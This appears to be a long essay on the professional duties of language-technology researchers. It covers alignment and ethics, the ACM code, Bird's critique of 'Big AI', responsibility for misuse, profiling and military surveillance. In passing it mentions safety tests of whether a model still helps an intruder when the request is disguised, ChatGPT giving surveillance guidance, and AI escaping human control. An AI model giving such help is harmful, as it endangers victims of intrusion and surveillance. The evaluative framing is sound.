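# Professional Responsibilities of Language-Technology Researchers toward Alignment and Ethics

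## Language technology, alignment and ethics: the background

Natural language processing (NLP) is research on computer methods that analyse, transform or produce human language, for example to translate, answer questions or turn speech into text. For decades its researchers seldom discussed what they owed the public. Hovy and Spruit (2016) pointed out in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* that these researchers had worked mostly on newspaper articles and novels, and so at some distance from the people who wrote them. When Hovy and Spruit searched the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic", they got three results, one of which was a book review.

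More than a billion people now use AI systems that rely on methods from language-technology research, and researchers in the field disagree about what professional responsibilities this gives them. Some want their colleagues to work on alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Others put ethics first, by which they mostly mean the harms that language technology already does to people. Still others would rather the field went back to studying language, or think that activism damages science.

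### The field and its society

The main professional body is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), founded in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics and renamed in 1968. Some people use "computational linguistics" for the whole field, while others use it only for the scientific side, which aims to explain how language works or how people process it. The engineering side aims to produce a working component, and the ACL's examples include speech recognisers, web search engines, text editors and language-teaching materials.

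The ACL holds a meeting every summer, sponsors two journals and has regional chapters for Europe (EACL), North America (NAACL) and the Asia-Pacific region (AACL). NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a conference paper is as important as a journal article is in many other disciplines. Most authors send an anonymous manuscript of four or eight pages to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a peer-review system that the conferences share. Once they have their reviews, they commit the paper to a conference, whose chairs accept or reject it. For its 2026 meeting the ACL invited work in more than thirty areas, from phonology and word segmentation to financial applications, models that write code, and AI agents.

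### How a benchmark paper works

Papers that introduce a better system have shaped the habits of NLP more than any other kind, though the ACL also accepts surveys, negative findings and position papers. The following invented example illustrates such a paper.

A team builds a program whose task is to label emails to a shop as complaints, questions or orders. The team collects 5,000 emails, pays two people to label each one, and settles any disagreements itself. It trains the program on 4,000 emails and holds back the other 1,000 as a test set. The score is accuracy, the share of test emails labeled correctly. The team then tests its own program, the best earlier system and a trivial one that labels every email a question.

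| System | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "question" | 520 | 52.0% |
| Best earlier system | 812 | 81.2% |
| New system | 846 | 84.6% |

The team reports a gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier system, which cuts errors by 18%, from 188 to 154. On a test set of this size, each score has a standard error of just over one point, so a half-point gain would have been little evidence of improvement. A careful team also removes parts of its system one at a time to find out which ones produced the gain. The test set becomes a benchmark once the team releases the emails and the scoring rule and other groups try to beat 84.6%.

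SQuAD is a widely used test of reading comprehension in which a system reads a paragraph and a question and returns a phrase from the paragraph. Its F1 score measures, out of 100, how closely the words match the answers people gave. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compared scores on the original test with scores on a version to which the researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added text that misled machines but not people. A strong system from 2017 scored 81 on the original and 39 on the altered version, one from 2018 scored 87 and 64, and one from 2019 scored 89 and 69. The original test had greatly overstated the 2017 system's ability. The later systems were still easier to fool than people, but their improvement was real, since they gained far more on the altered version than on the original.

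### From predicting words to general AI systems

What changed between 2017 and 2018 was the use of language models. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

For a long time, engineers used small language models as parts of other systems. For example, a speech recogniser could not tell "two late" from "too late" by sound alone, so it picked the phrase the language model rated more probable.

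Training such a model means adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the words that came next in the training text. The usual penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.39 if p is 0.25 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. Because the right answer is always the next word in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on far more text than any team could pay people to annotate.

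From 2018 it became normal to train a neural network on a large amount of text ("pretraining") before training it on the small labelled set for the task at hand. BERT, the 2018 system in Bowman's comparison, was pretrained this way, although it learned to fill in missing words inside a sentence rather than to continue one. In the shop's case, the program would learn English during pretraining and would need the 4,000 labelled emails only to learn the three labels. Bowman noted that BERT did slightly worse than chance on one small test of common-sense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model with a nearly identical architecture, got 96% right.

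With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, users could describe a task in plain words, perhaps with a few examples, and often get a usable result with no further training. Building an email classifier had once been a research project, but now anyone could type a request for one. Developers then trained models of this type on human-written answers and on people's ratings of the models' own answers, so that they followed instructions more reliably. Later, developers also trained them on problems with checkable solutions, such as code that must pass tests. These are the large language models (LLMs) at the centre of today's general AI systems.

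By late 2026 such systems work as agents. Given a goal, they write and run programs, look up information and correct their own mistakes. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

### Alignment, ethics work and AI safety

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend, including when people cannot easily check its work. Bowman divides the problem in two. Developers have to train the system towards the right objective, and the system has to adopt that objective in a form that still holds in unfamiliar situations. To study alignment, researchers could give people with no medical training an AI model that has plenty of medical knowledge but sometimes produces persuasive wrong answers. The researchers would look for a procedure that lets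 these people reach correct answers reliably, such as having two copies of the model argue opposite sides. Doctors would grade the results at the end. The laypeople represent everyone who may one day have to supervise a system with more knowledge than they have, when no expert is available to check its answers.

*Ethics work* is research and professional practice concerned with harms and benefits to people, such as bias, privacy, consent, labour, exclusion and environmental cost. For the invented email paper, an obvious task is to break the score down by who wrote the emails. Suppose 100 of the test emails came from people writing in a second language, and the new system labelled 72 of them correctly, against 774 of the other 900. The overall score is still 84.6%, but it is 72% for emails by second-language writers and 86% for the rest. Rachael Tatman's study of gender and dialect bias in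 YouTube's automatic captions, in ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), is an example of this type of research.

Ethics work also covers how researchers treat the people who help them. If the email team paid one cent a label and each label took twenty seconds, all 10,000 labels would cost $100 and the workers would earn $1.80 an hour. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk* that workers on that online marketplace, where many NLP researchers hired their annotators, earned less than two dollars an hour on average. A fifth of the workers in the surveys they used said that they needed the money to make ends meet. Remedies can also cause harm. The linguist Emily M. Bender, in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, lists poor performance on stigmatised varieties of a language among the field's harms and adds that better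 coverage of those varieties makes surveillance of their speakers easier.

*AI safety* is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. One task is to test, before a model's release, whether it will help an untrained user break into a hospital's computer network, and whether it still refuses when the user disguises the request. Alignment is only one part of AI safety, since a model that helps the intruder is doing what its user intends.

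People disagree about what the term "AI safety" should cover, for example, whether it should include a biased program for screening job applicants. The disagreement matters because, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), boundaries between disciplines affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them outsiders treat as experts.

### A short chronology

- **2011:** Fort and colleagues ask the field to value ethics above cost savings when it hires crowd workers.
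- **November 2014:** ATALA, the French NLP society, holds a study day on ethics, the first scientific meeting on the subject according to Fort and Névéol (2024), in *Journée Éthique et TAL 2024*.
- **June 2015:** A French workshop on NLP and ethics, ETeRNAL, meets in Caen.
- **August 2016:** Hovy and Spruit present their paper on the social impact of NLP at the ACL's annual meeting in Berlin.
- **December 2016:** An NLP researcher publishes a draft code of ethics for bodies such as the ACL, compiled from the codes of older professional societies.
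- **April 2017:** The ACL's first workshop on ethics in NLP takes place in Valencia, with thirteen papers.
- **June 2018:** A second workshop follows in New Orleans, and ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2018) includes a paper on AI safety disclosures.
- **March 2020:** The ACL adopts the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the general society for computing.
- **October 2021:** Bowman publishes *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, which Bowman described as an attempt to introduce NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk.
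- **2022:** Bowman starts an alignment research group at New York University and encourages others in the field to take up such concerns.
- **2026:** The ACL's call for papers lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" as one area and "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" as another.

### Three questions in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether they have a duty to address the harms their technology makes possible. Fort (2014), in *Journée d'étude Éthique et TAL*, opened the French study day with a question from Michel Simard of Canada's National Research Council that the programme called taboo: how far are researchers morally responsible when their technology makes abuses, crimes and violations of individual rights possible? In the call for papers for the next year's workshop, Fort (2015), in *Workshop on NLP and Ethics*, asked whether researchers should be whistle-blowers. The organisers of ACL's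 *Second Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing* assumed that more data and computing power bring "increased responsibility", and Bowman writes of an "ethical obligation" to inform, and if necessary pressure, those who can prevent harm. In a 2021 paper quoted by Bender, however, Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis and Nikolaos Aletras warn of a "threat of moralism", meaning the belief that research should have ethical goals beyond the disinterested pursuit of knowledge.

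Researchers may disagree about what their duty covers. One may accept that annotators deserve fair pay but deny any responsibility for what a government later does with a published method. The chairs of the 2021 NAACL ethics committee defined the scope fairly broadly, including the environment, crowd workers, the people whose data researchers use, future users, others whom the software affects, and possibly social structures. They did not mention AI systems that escape human control. In the same year, Bowman asked NLP researchers to take that possibility seriously and to deal with present harms too.

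*Whose duty is it?* Hovy and Spruit leave the decision to refuse military funding to the individual, but they doubt that individuals can do much about the misuse of published methods and look to the community as a whole. Fort and colleagues turn to funders, who could require fair labour practices as a condition of a grant. Bender points out limits to relying on university ethics boards. The people at risk often do not meet the boards' definition of a human subject, and some of the research takes place outside universities, where the employer sets the rules. In the email example, the student who set the one-cent rate, the chairs who accepted the paper and the company that later installed the classifier could each have asked about the wages or about the 72%, but the field has not agreed on which of them had a duty to ask.

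## What a professional duty to the public good requires

People in NLP use the word "ethics" for at least four duties, and the team with the 5,000 shop emails could face all of them. It has to report its accuracy honestly and pay its annotators fairly. It also has to think about what companies might do with the classifier, and tell its readers. If the shop wanted a version that identifies customers likely to sue, so that staff could stall them, the team might have to refuse. And someone could urge the team to stop working on shop emails and instead write software that puts official letters into plain language, because more people need that.

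A professional duty to the public good requires researchers to conduct research properly, foresee and disclose its effects, refuse some work, and take up beneficial work. Researchers often fail to distinguish these duties. ACL's ethics committee noted in the *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) that not everyone recognises the difference between scientific integrity, deontology (roughly, the rules of a profession) and ethics.

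The ACL's most detailed rules are about proper conduct. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) prohibits authors from inventing data, leaving out results in a way that misleads, or studying people without their informed consent. Authors who keep using a test they know to be flawed must admit the flaw. Anyone who finds a new way to make a model behave harmfully must try to warn the developers and wait at least 30 days before publishing it.

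Disclosure in the wider sense is harder because it involves guessing about the future. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how researchers talk to the news media, treats open discussion of problematic uses as obligatory. It advises researchers to be ready to explain what their colleagues should have done differently, or why nobody should have attempted the work at all. The chairs of the 2021 NAACL ethics committee conceded that no researcher can predict effects perfectly, so this duty can require no more than a reasonable effort.

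A researcher can accept the duty of proper conduct and, without contradiction, deny any duty to take up beneficial work. Proper conduct limits how people do the research they have chosen, and someone who published nothing would never violate it. The duty exists because readers rely on the reported numbers, and because annotators and other participants trust the researcher to treat them properly. Neither reason obliges the researcher to choose topics that benefit strangers. A linguist who spends forty years on Finnish vowels and reports the findings honestly has not wronged the patients who would have gained from better medical software.

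Deriving one duty from the other requires a further premise, such as that taxpayers fund research and deserve something back, that people with rare skills should spend some of their time helping others, or that whoever helped create a danger should help reduce it. These premises imply different obligations. The last would bind the people who developed language models far more tightly than it would bind the linguist. Refusal is also separate, since a person who turns down the shop's request has not agreed to work on anything else. The closest link is between disclosure and refusal, because a researcher who writes that a program will mainly help companies stall their customers will find it awkward to release it anyway.

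### The code the ACL adopted

In December 2016 the NLP researcher Hal Daumé III pointed out that the ACL had no code of ethics, and neither did the two main machine-learning organisations Daumé belonged to. This was very unusual. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the British Computer Society, the engineers' society IEEE, the Linguistic Society of America and the Chartered Institute of Linguists all had codes of ethics or conduct, and most required people to agree to their code to join.

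Daumé took the case for a code from teaching materials on engineering ethics. A code gives members a framework for their judgments and publicly commits them to minimum standards. It also supports people who want to act ethically, for instance when an employer pressures them not to, and gives the society a formal basis for investigating members who act unethically. Daumé then drafted a code by copying the existing ones with small edits. Much of the draft dealt with proper conduct, but it also included researchers' duties to contribute to human well-being and to make a reasonable effort to prevent others from misinterpreting their results.

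The ACL eventually adopted the ACM's 2018 code instead of writing its own, replacing "ACM member" with "ACL member" and rewording one clause. ACM (2018) sets out 25 principles, nearly all of them things a computing professional "should" do. According to the preamble, the public good is always the primary consideration, and the code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems. Members therefore have to weigh the principles against each other themselves.

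Under Clause 1.1, computing professionals must use their skills, individually and collectively, for the benefit of society and the environment. When groups' interests conflict, they should give priority to the less advantaged. The team should therefore care that the email classifier gets only 72% right for second-language writers before releasing it, and a laboratory should count the electricity used in training a large model before releasing it. This clause comes closest to a duty to take up beneficial work, but professionals are only "encouraged" to volunteer for the public good.

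Clause 1.2, on avoiding harm, covers accidental as well as intended harm. If well-meant work causes harm, those responsible must undo or reduce it as far as they can. Suppose a customer finds her home address in the published emails. The team should take the file down, remove the address and tell everyone who downloaded the old version. When people can download a model and run it themselves, much less can be undone after release because nobody can recall the copies, so most of the care has to come before it. Under the clause, professionals must also report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

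Under clause 1.3, the team should disclose the limits of its system, and under 2.5, developers should take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's risks, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. Under clause 2.9, on security, the best option may be not to build the system if misuse or harm is predictable. The privacy clause, 1.6, could be the most demanding for anyone who publishes a dataset, because professionals should not use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. The customers wrote to the shop to get their money back, and did not agree to have their messages used to train a classifier. Read literally, the clause would rule out much of the text that researchers have copied from the web.

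The ACM illustrates these clauses with an invented case. A medical team has linked anonymous genetic results, anonymous diagnoses and public social-media posts, with approval from its ethics board. One member, Quinn, wants to publish the linking software so that others can check it for bugs. The ACM advises Quinn to go back to the board first, because releasing the software may amount to releasing the merged data, and to consider sharing it only on request. The case shows how good scientific practice, which is Quinn's motive, can conflict with avoiding harm.

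Clause 4.2, the one the ACL reworded, deals with breaches. Members should encourage everyone in the field, including non-members, to follow the code. A member who recognises a breach "should consider" reporting it to the ACL, which may take remedial action. The ACL's version omits the ACM original's reference to a written enforcement policy. So a researcher who notices the customer's address in a colleague's dataset should raise it with the colleague if that is reasonable (clause 4.1) and should consider reporting it, but is not strictly obliged to report it.

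### Whether NLP is a profession

NLP researchers, like anyone else, may train and publish models without a licence, whereas doctors need a licence, can lose it, and owe patients a duty of care that courts will enforce. Bird (2026), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, cites the legal scholar Bryan Choi for the point that software engineering is not a recognised profession and that codes of conduct count for little when courts decide who owes a duty of care. Researchers must still obey the privacy and copyright laws that apply to everyone.

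The societies' own penalties are mild by comparison. Under its enforcement procedures, the ACM can admonish members, bar them from conferences or expel them, and a decision by its full Council requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. Expelled members can still work in computing. An ACM committee reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the association received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, and that 2 to 5 of these were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It received about 100 complaints a year about publications, many of them presumably about plagiarism. Computing professionals may seldom breach the code, but it seems more likely that few people think of reporting a colleague for neglecting the public good.

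The ACL applies the code when it reviews papers, and people who register for its 2026 meeting agree to follow it. ACL's *Code of Conduct* directs reports of violations to the society's conduct committee or its board. The society has a detailed list of penalties only for misconduct in publishing and reviewing. *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) lists reprimands, the removal of papers, and bans of one to five years on submitting or reviewing. A five-year ban could end a doctoral student's career but would hardly affect an engineer at a company that publishes nothing. The ethics committee has a broader remit but mostly teaches and encourages. ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026) describe the committee's tutorials, its reading list and its part in choosing winners of a social impact award.

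NLP has no licensing system, so one common argument for professional duties does not apply to it. On that argument, the public gives doctors a monopoly and gets special obligations in return, but ACL members have no monopoly. They have promised to follow the ACM code, and they can often see what a system will do before outsiders can, which is a reason to speak up whether or not they have promised anything. How much the promise adds is doubtful. People make it by registering for a conference, and the ACM intends its code for anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", which now includes a large part of humanity. It is hard to derive one profession's special obligations from a text that broad.

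### Bird's case for action by the ACL

Steven Bird, of Charles Darwin University in Australia, takes the promise at its word. The argument in Bird's paper for the ACL's 2026 meeting has four steps:

1. The ACL's code makes the public good paramount, and it applies to members' conduct as well as to their papers.
2. Members' work enables "Big AI", meaning the large AI companies and the political influence that goes with them.
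3. Big AI does more harm than good.
4. The ACL must therefore act as a community.

In the first version of the same paper, Bird (2025) accused language engineers of "supplying critical talent to plutocrats and kleptocrats". The published abstract describes them as having good motives that others exploit.

Bird makes seven proposals for the ACL. It should hold members to the public-good principle, protect itself from corporate influence, and use its calls for papers to return the focus to human language and encourage smaller models. It should create one track for critical research, with reviewers who will not defend the status quo, and another for policy research. It should issue public statements on the harms of language models. It should also set out a vision of research that sustains life, drawing for example on the ethics of care or on methods led by local communities.

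Although the code binds each member, Bird argues that it is more realistic to change what the ACL expects than to rely on individuals to follow the code when their colleagues do not. Bird bases this on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's levels of moral development. Someone who follows the code when colleagues do not must act on universal principles against the expectations of the group, and in Kohlberg's scheme only a minority of adults reach that level. Most people do what others expect of someone in their role.

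The practical point does not depend on Kohlberg. A student who alone refuses to work with large models loses publications and job offers without changing the field, whereas a shared rule spreads those losses. But this argument concerns what would work, and does not release anyone from the promise. A community also acts only through particular people. The ACL's ethics website lists "heightened ethical responsibilities" for those who organise ACL events, which identifies more definitely who should act.

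The code does make the public good paramount, but it does not define the public good or specify who decides when members disagree about it. Bird's second step is plausible but not rigorous. Bird says that the ACL "might be" the largest publisher of peer-reviewed research on large language models, but that research includes papers that expose the models' faults, and companies do much of their own work. The linguist Mark Liberman, in the comments on *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, traces such models to neuropsychology, physics and coding theory, among other fields. We cannot tell from the number of papers how much later or weaker the companies' systems would have been without the ACL.

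The argument depends mostly on the claim of net harm, which Bird supports by describing three crises. In the ecological crisis, data centres add emissions, electronic waste, mining and water use when people have already crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have proposed for keeping the Earth stable. In the meaning crisis, language models weaken critical thinking, creative work and democracy. In the language crisis, a flood of text in dominant languages crowds out small languages, whose speakers already face displacement and persecution. Bird calls the three a "metacrisis" because they worsen each other. Mining and climate disasters drive communities off their land, and communities that lose their languages also lose knowledge of how to look after the land.

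Some of these harms are real and serious, but the evidence does not establish AI's net effect. The six boundaries show that the planet is in trouble, but not how much of the trouble comes from AI. Bird claims that Big AI's business model depends on addiction, but cites an article about social media. Bird also describes the causes of language loss as social and political, and beyond the power of language technology to solve, so it is unclear how much the technology contributes to the loss. As for AI's benefits, Bird quotes the consulting firm McKinsey's promises about ending poverty and providing education for all, and calls such benefits imaginary.

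A defender of the companies can answer that AI is already beneficial. Many of the billion or more people who use it get help that they would otherwise have paid an expert for or gone without, and it does useful work in software and mathematics. If these systems help to find even a few important medicines or cleaner sources of energy, the gain could exceed the damage from data centres many times over, and a society that discouraged the research would share the blame for the delay. Popularity is weak evidence of benefit, since cigarettes were popular too, and a billion users is still a minority of humanity. But it is wrong to call the benefits "imaginary", and since some are real, somebody has to estimate both the benefits and the harms. Bird does not do this, and the defender's medicines are also only a hope, so neither net harm nor net benefit has been proven.

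Bird may not need the full claim. If members contribute to some serious harms, and the ACL could reduce them with little effort, that would be enough to justify a track for policy research and what Bird calls an easy first step, that the society stop repeating exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Steering the whole field away from large models would need something much closer to the full claim. In a keynote at the same meeting, Philip Resnik also said that hasty deployment of AI systems had significantly harmed people. But as *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* reports it, the talk started from the field's mission to add to human knowledge and did not judge the industry as a whole.

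Action by the society can run into the ACL's own policy on political statements, under which the board normally makes none. The board will consider an exception only if the issue directly relates to the society's purposes, the statement concerns governments or organisations and not individuals, and there is strong evidence that a large part of the membership agrees and that nobody will feel shut out. The case for this restraint is that members from many countries joined to do science together. If the ACL takes sides on whether the AI industry does net harm, members who disagree may doubt that it will review their papers fairly.

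Bird reports that critics called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet". Bird replies that building language models is already political and that those who want to keep politics out are defending arrangements that suit them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks silence is neutral, but it gives no reason to prefer Bird's politics to someone else's. That reason has to come from the evidence of harm.

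### Three excuses

Bird also rejects three things that researchers say in their own defence. One is that **someone else will do it anyway**. Even when this is true, it doesn't excuse the researcher, just as a burglar isn't excused because another burglar is coming tomorrow. If it did, researchers would also deserve no credit for their useful results, since someone else would have produced those too. And it is often only partly true, because the rival might have needed another year, in which others could have prepared, or might have chosen a different problem.

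A better version of this argument is that the next person would be less careful. If the email team turns down a contract and it goes to a team that never checks its results on second-language writers, customers who write in a second language are worse off. This can be a good reason to take part, but it depends on facts that the person making the argument has a motive to get wrong. The careful team should at least be able to say what it will do differently and when it would walk away.

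Another excuse is that **technology solves social problems**, so work that connects people must be good. Technology sometimes does help, as when automatic captions let a deaf person follow a lecture. But the ACM's clause on harm also applies to well-meant work, and good intentions do not show that a particular project helps. For example, a team might say that its multilingual model will rescue small languages. Bird objects that most people in the world are multilingual and already use a larger language to get information and earn a living, that 90% of languages outside the most populous have no standard writing system, and that there will never be enough data for them. The team may have an answer to these objections for a particular language, but it would have to ask the speakers.

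The third excuse is that **my part is tiny**. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. The other three, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) summarises them, are that people treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", blame the computer, and own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her analysis to machine learning. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to see who caused what. This explains how people escape blame, but gives no reason to think they deserve to.

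Each person's share of responsibility for a harm depends on how it is calculated. Suppose an insurer installs a program that reads claim letters and wrongly rejects 1,100 valid claims. To make the program accurate enough to install, the insurer needed data from any six research teams, and eleven had published suitable data. Splitting responsibility equally makes each team answerable for 100 claims. But if a team's share is measured by the difference it made, every team's share is zero, because if any one team had not published its data, the insurer would still have had ten datasets and the same 1,100 people would have lost their claims.

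*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2003) proposes a measure between these two. A team's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other teams that would have had to hold back before this team's choice decided the outcome. Here k is five, so the team's degree of responsibility is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the same value for each voter in an election won by 11 votes to 0.

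| Teams that published data | Equal share of the 1,100 claims | Claims saved if one team had held back | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 183 | 1,100 | 1 |
| 11 | 100 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 105 | 10 | 0 | 1/100 |

The degrees in the last column are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 6 with six teams and about 1.8 with eleven. Each team's degree falls as more teams publish, even though the same 1,100 people lose their claims. The measure also ignores how much each party contributed. In one example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a voter with a single vote has a degree of 1/2 even though another voter controls 1,000. The insurer, which could have prevented all the losses by not installing the program, has a degree of 1 in every row, and this does not reduce the teams' degrees.

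The teams' knowledge also matters. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what that person knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen, only one of whom is responsible for a death. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame of 1/10. Researchers who publish datasets without knowing which one a harmful product will use are in a similar position, and the team whose data the company picks is mostly unlucky. Even this measure covers only causes and expectations. A team that warned readers not to use its data on insurance claims and a team that never considered the risk could have the same degree of blame, although only the first did its duty.

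## Responsibility for misuse and harmful applications

Hovy and Spruit argued that by 2016 NLP research could directly affect the people whose words it studied, because researchers had turned to social media, where the writers are living people. People choose some of their words to present themselves in a certain way, but they also reveal their age or background without meaning to, and a program can learn to recognise the signs. Research on text had in effect become research on human subjects, although ethics boards seldom treated it that way.

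Hovy and Spruit sorted the resulting problems by source. *Exclusion* comes from the data. A system trained mostly on one group's language works worse for everyone else, as the shop's email classifier did for second-language writers. *Overgeneralisation* comes from the model, which returns an answer about everyone even when the evidence is weak. A program that guesses age from writing style might send someone retirement congratulations on their thirtieth birthday. That mistake does little harm, but the same program trained on different data could guess religion or sexual orientation. Hovy and Spruit suggest asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer.

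*Exposure* comes from the choice of research topics. If many studies reported that one group's dialect was hard to process, readers might start to see the group itself as abnormal (overexposure). Neglecting languages is also a problem (underexposure). Of the 31 most frequent languages in a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 had no treebank, a collection of sentences with marked grammar that researchers used to train and test language tools.

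*Dual use* differs from exclusion and overgeneralisation because the harm usually depends on a decision by someone other than the researcher. Analysis of writing style can establish who wrote a historical document, but it can also unmask an anonymous dissident. Hovy and Spruit thought statistical corrections could reduce the other two problems, but they had no such remedy for dual use.

### When a researcher answers for later use

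Hovy and Spruit wrote that researchers "may not directly be held responsible" for unintended consequences but can draw attention to them. This seems too lenient in some cases and about right in others. A researcher plausibly shares responsibility for what others do with a paper if the harm was foreseeable, the paper made a real difference to it, and the researcher had an alternative.

A harm is foreseeable if a competent person in the field could have described it before publication, including who would probably cause it. Knowing that people can misuse anything is not enough. A paper makes a real difference if it makes the harm more likely, larger or easier to carry out. It would be too strict to require that the harm be impossible without the paper, because that would excuse all eleven teams whose data the insurer could have used. An alternative is open if the researcher could reasonably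 have done something safer, such as publishing the findings without the program.

All three conditions are matters of degree. The person who misuses the work normally deserves more blame than the researcher, but that does not clear the researcher.

### Prison terms, personal traits and intercepted calls

At the ACL's EMNLP conference in 2019, Huajie Chen and colleagues presented a program, trained on published court records, that predicts the prison term for each charge in a Chinese criminal case and uses those terms to predict the overall sentence. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), Leins, Lau and Baldwin used their paper to ask whether some topics should be off-limits.

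They first noted that Chen's team mentioned no ethics review and no contact with the defendants. The team had removed first names but left surnames and places, which could identify someone from an ethnic minority in a thinly populated area. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still imply that the person was guilty. Publishing the data is enough to expose the defendants, even if nobody misuses it.

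Leins and colleagues thought the main problem with Chen's sentencing program was its intended use. Chen's team suggested in their paper that judges could use it to check their colleagues' sentences, so the use was explicit as well as foreseeable. Leins and colleagues asked how much weight a judge would give the predicted sentence and what biases the program had learned from past sentences. They also thought it arguable that courts should not use algorithms for such decisions at all. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), China's government is now pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences, which could make appeals harder for defence lawyers.

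It is much less clear that the 2019 paper made a difference. Chen's team built on a popular public competition, other groups had published similar datasets, and Ryan and colleagues identify the company iFlyTek as a major supplier of the language models in China's justice system. Still, the team could have removed the remaining names, involved legal authorities, or measured the demographic bias that it mentioned only as a possibility. So the team bears clear responsibility for exposing the defendants, but probably little for the sentences that Chinese courts pass today.

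*SPARC* (2026) traces research on inferring personal traits from text, from 2013 competitions in which teams predicted authors' age and gender to a 2024 study in which Robin Staab and colleagues used language models to infer eight attributes of people from 520 real Reddit profiles. Language models have made such inference more accurate and easier to scale, as *Beyond PII* (2025) points out. The reduction in labour may matter most. An analyst who spends fifteen minutes on each person can profile 32 people in an eight-hour day, and would need more than 300 working days for 10,000 people. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) argues more generally that the less human labour an attack needs, the greater the threat.

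The program's mistakes make the harm worse. Suppose that 200 of those 10,000 people belong to a banned religious group, and that the program classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly. It will flag 180 members and 980 other people, so 84% of the people it flags will not belong to the group.

Harm from profiling research is easy to foresee because the task is to find out what people have not chosen to reveal. A paper's effect depends on when it appears. The early competitions helped establish the methods, while a profiling program published today competes with general models that anyone can use. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on surveillance for 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. But *Beyond Data Privacy* notes that researchers have mostly tested on clean text chosen because it contains personal information,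 whereas real posts are messy. A paper that made profiling work on messy posts could still help a police state considerably.

Staab's team did not release its Reddit profiles, but researchers can use SynthPAI, a public dataset of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the roles of invented people. Its makers checked their conclusions against real data, so others can study the risk without exposing anyone. Researchers can also work on defences. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a program that rewrites a person's posts to make inference harder, and also offers its own way to trace which posts gave the person away.

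Responsibility for misuse is harder to assign when a method is general, because someone who improves it cannot know most of its uses. Language modelling is such a method. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025), a study of papers from 1979 to 2024, found that it had the broadest influence of any topic, both on other research and on patents, news and policy documents.

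*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), published by the Associated Press, reported, for example, that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, and that AI had often helped it to minimise civilian casualties. Fortune reported that Microsoft later said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the army was also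 training its own language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations.

A researcher who improved machine translation ten years before its military use bears little responsibility for that use. The researcher could foresee it only in general terms, their paper was one of thousands and made little difference, and abandoning work on translation would have deprived patients, refugees and many others of great benefits.

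Responsibility for misuse depends on how close the work is to a particular use and on the language involved. Ryan and colleagues report that China's government is developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in those languages. The government has to fund this work itself because most commercial models handle these languages too poorly and companies have little reason to improve them. A good collection of transcribed Uyghur phone calls might therefore make a much larger difference than one more paper on transcribing English, which would change almost nothing. The same collection would also help to remedy the exclusion of Uyghur speakers, so a researcher cannot judge the work by considering Hovy and Spruit's categories one at a time.

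### Military research

Military use has always been a realistic prospect in NLP. Hovy and Spruit note that workshops funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped form the field in the 1990s. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) traces military language technology back to DARPA's TIPSTER programme for finding and extracting information. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes NATO research groups looking for uses of current models.

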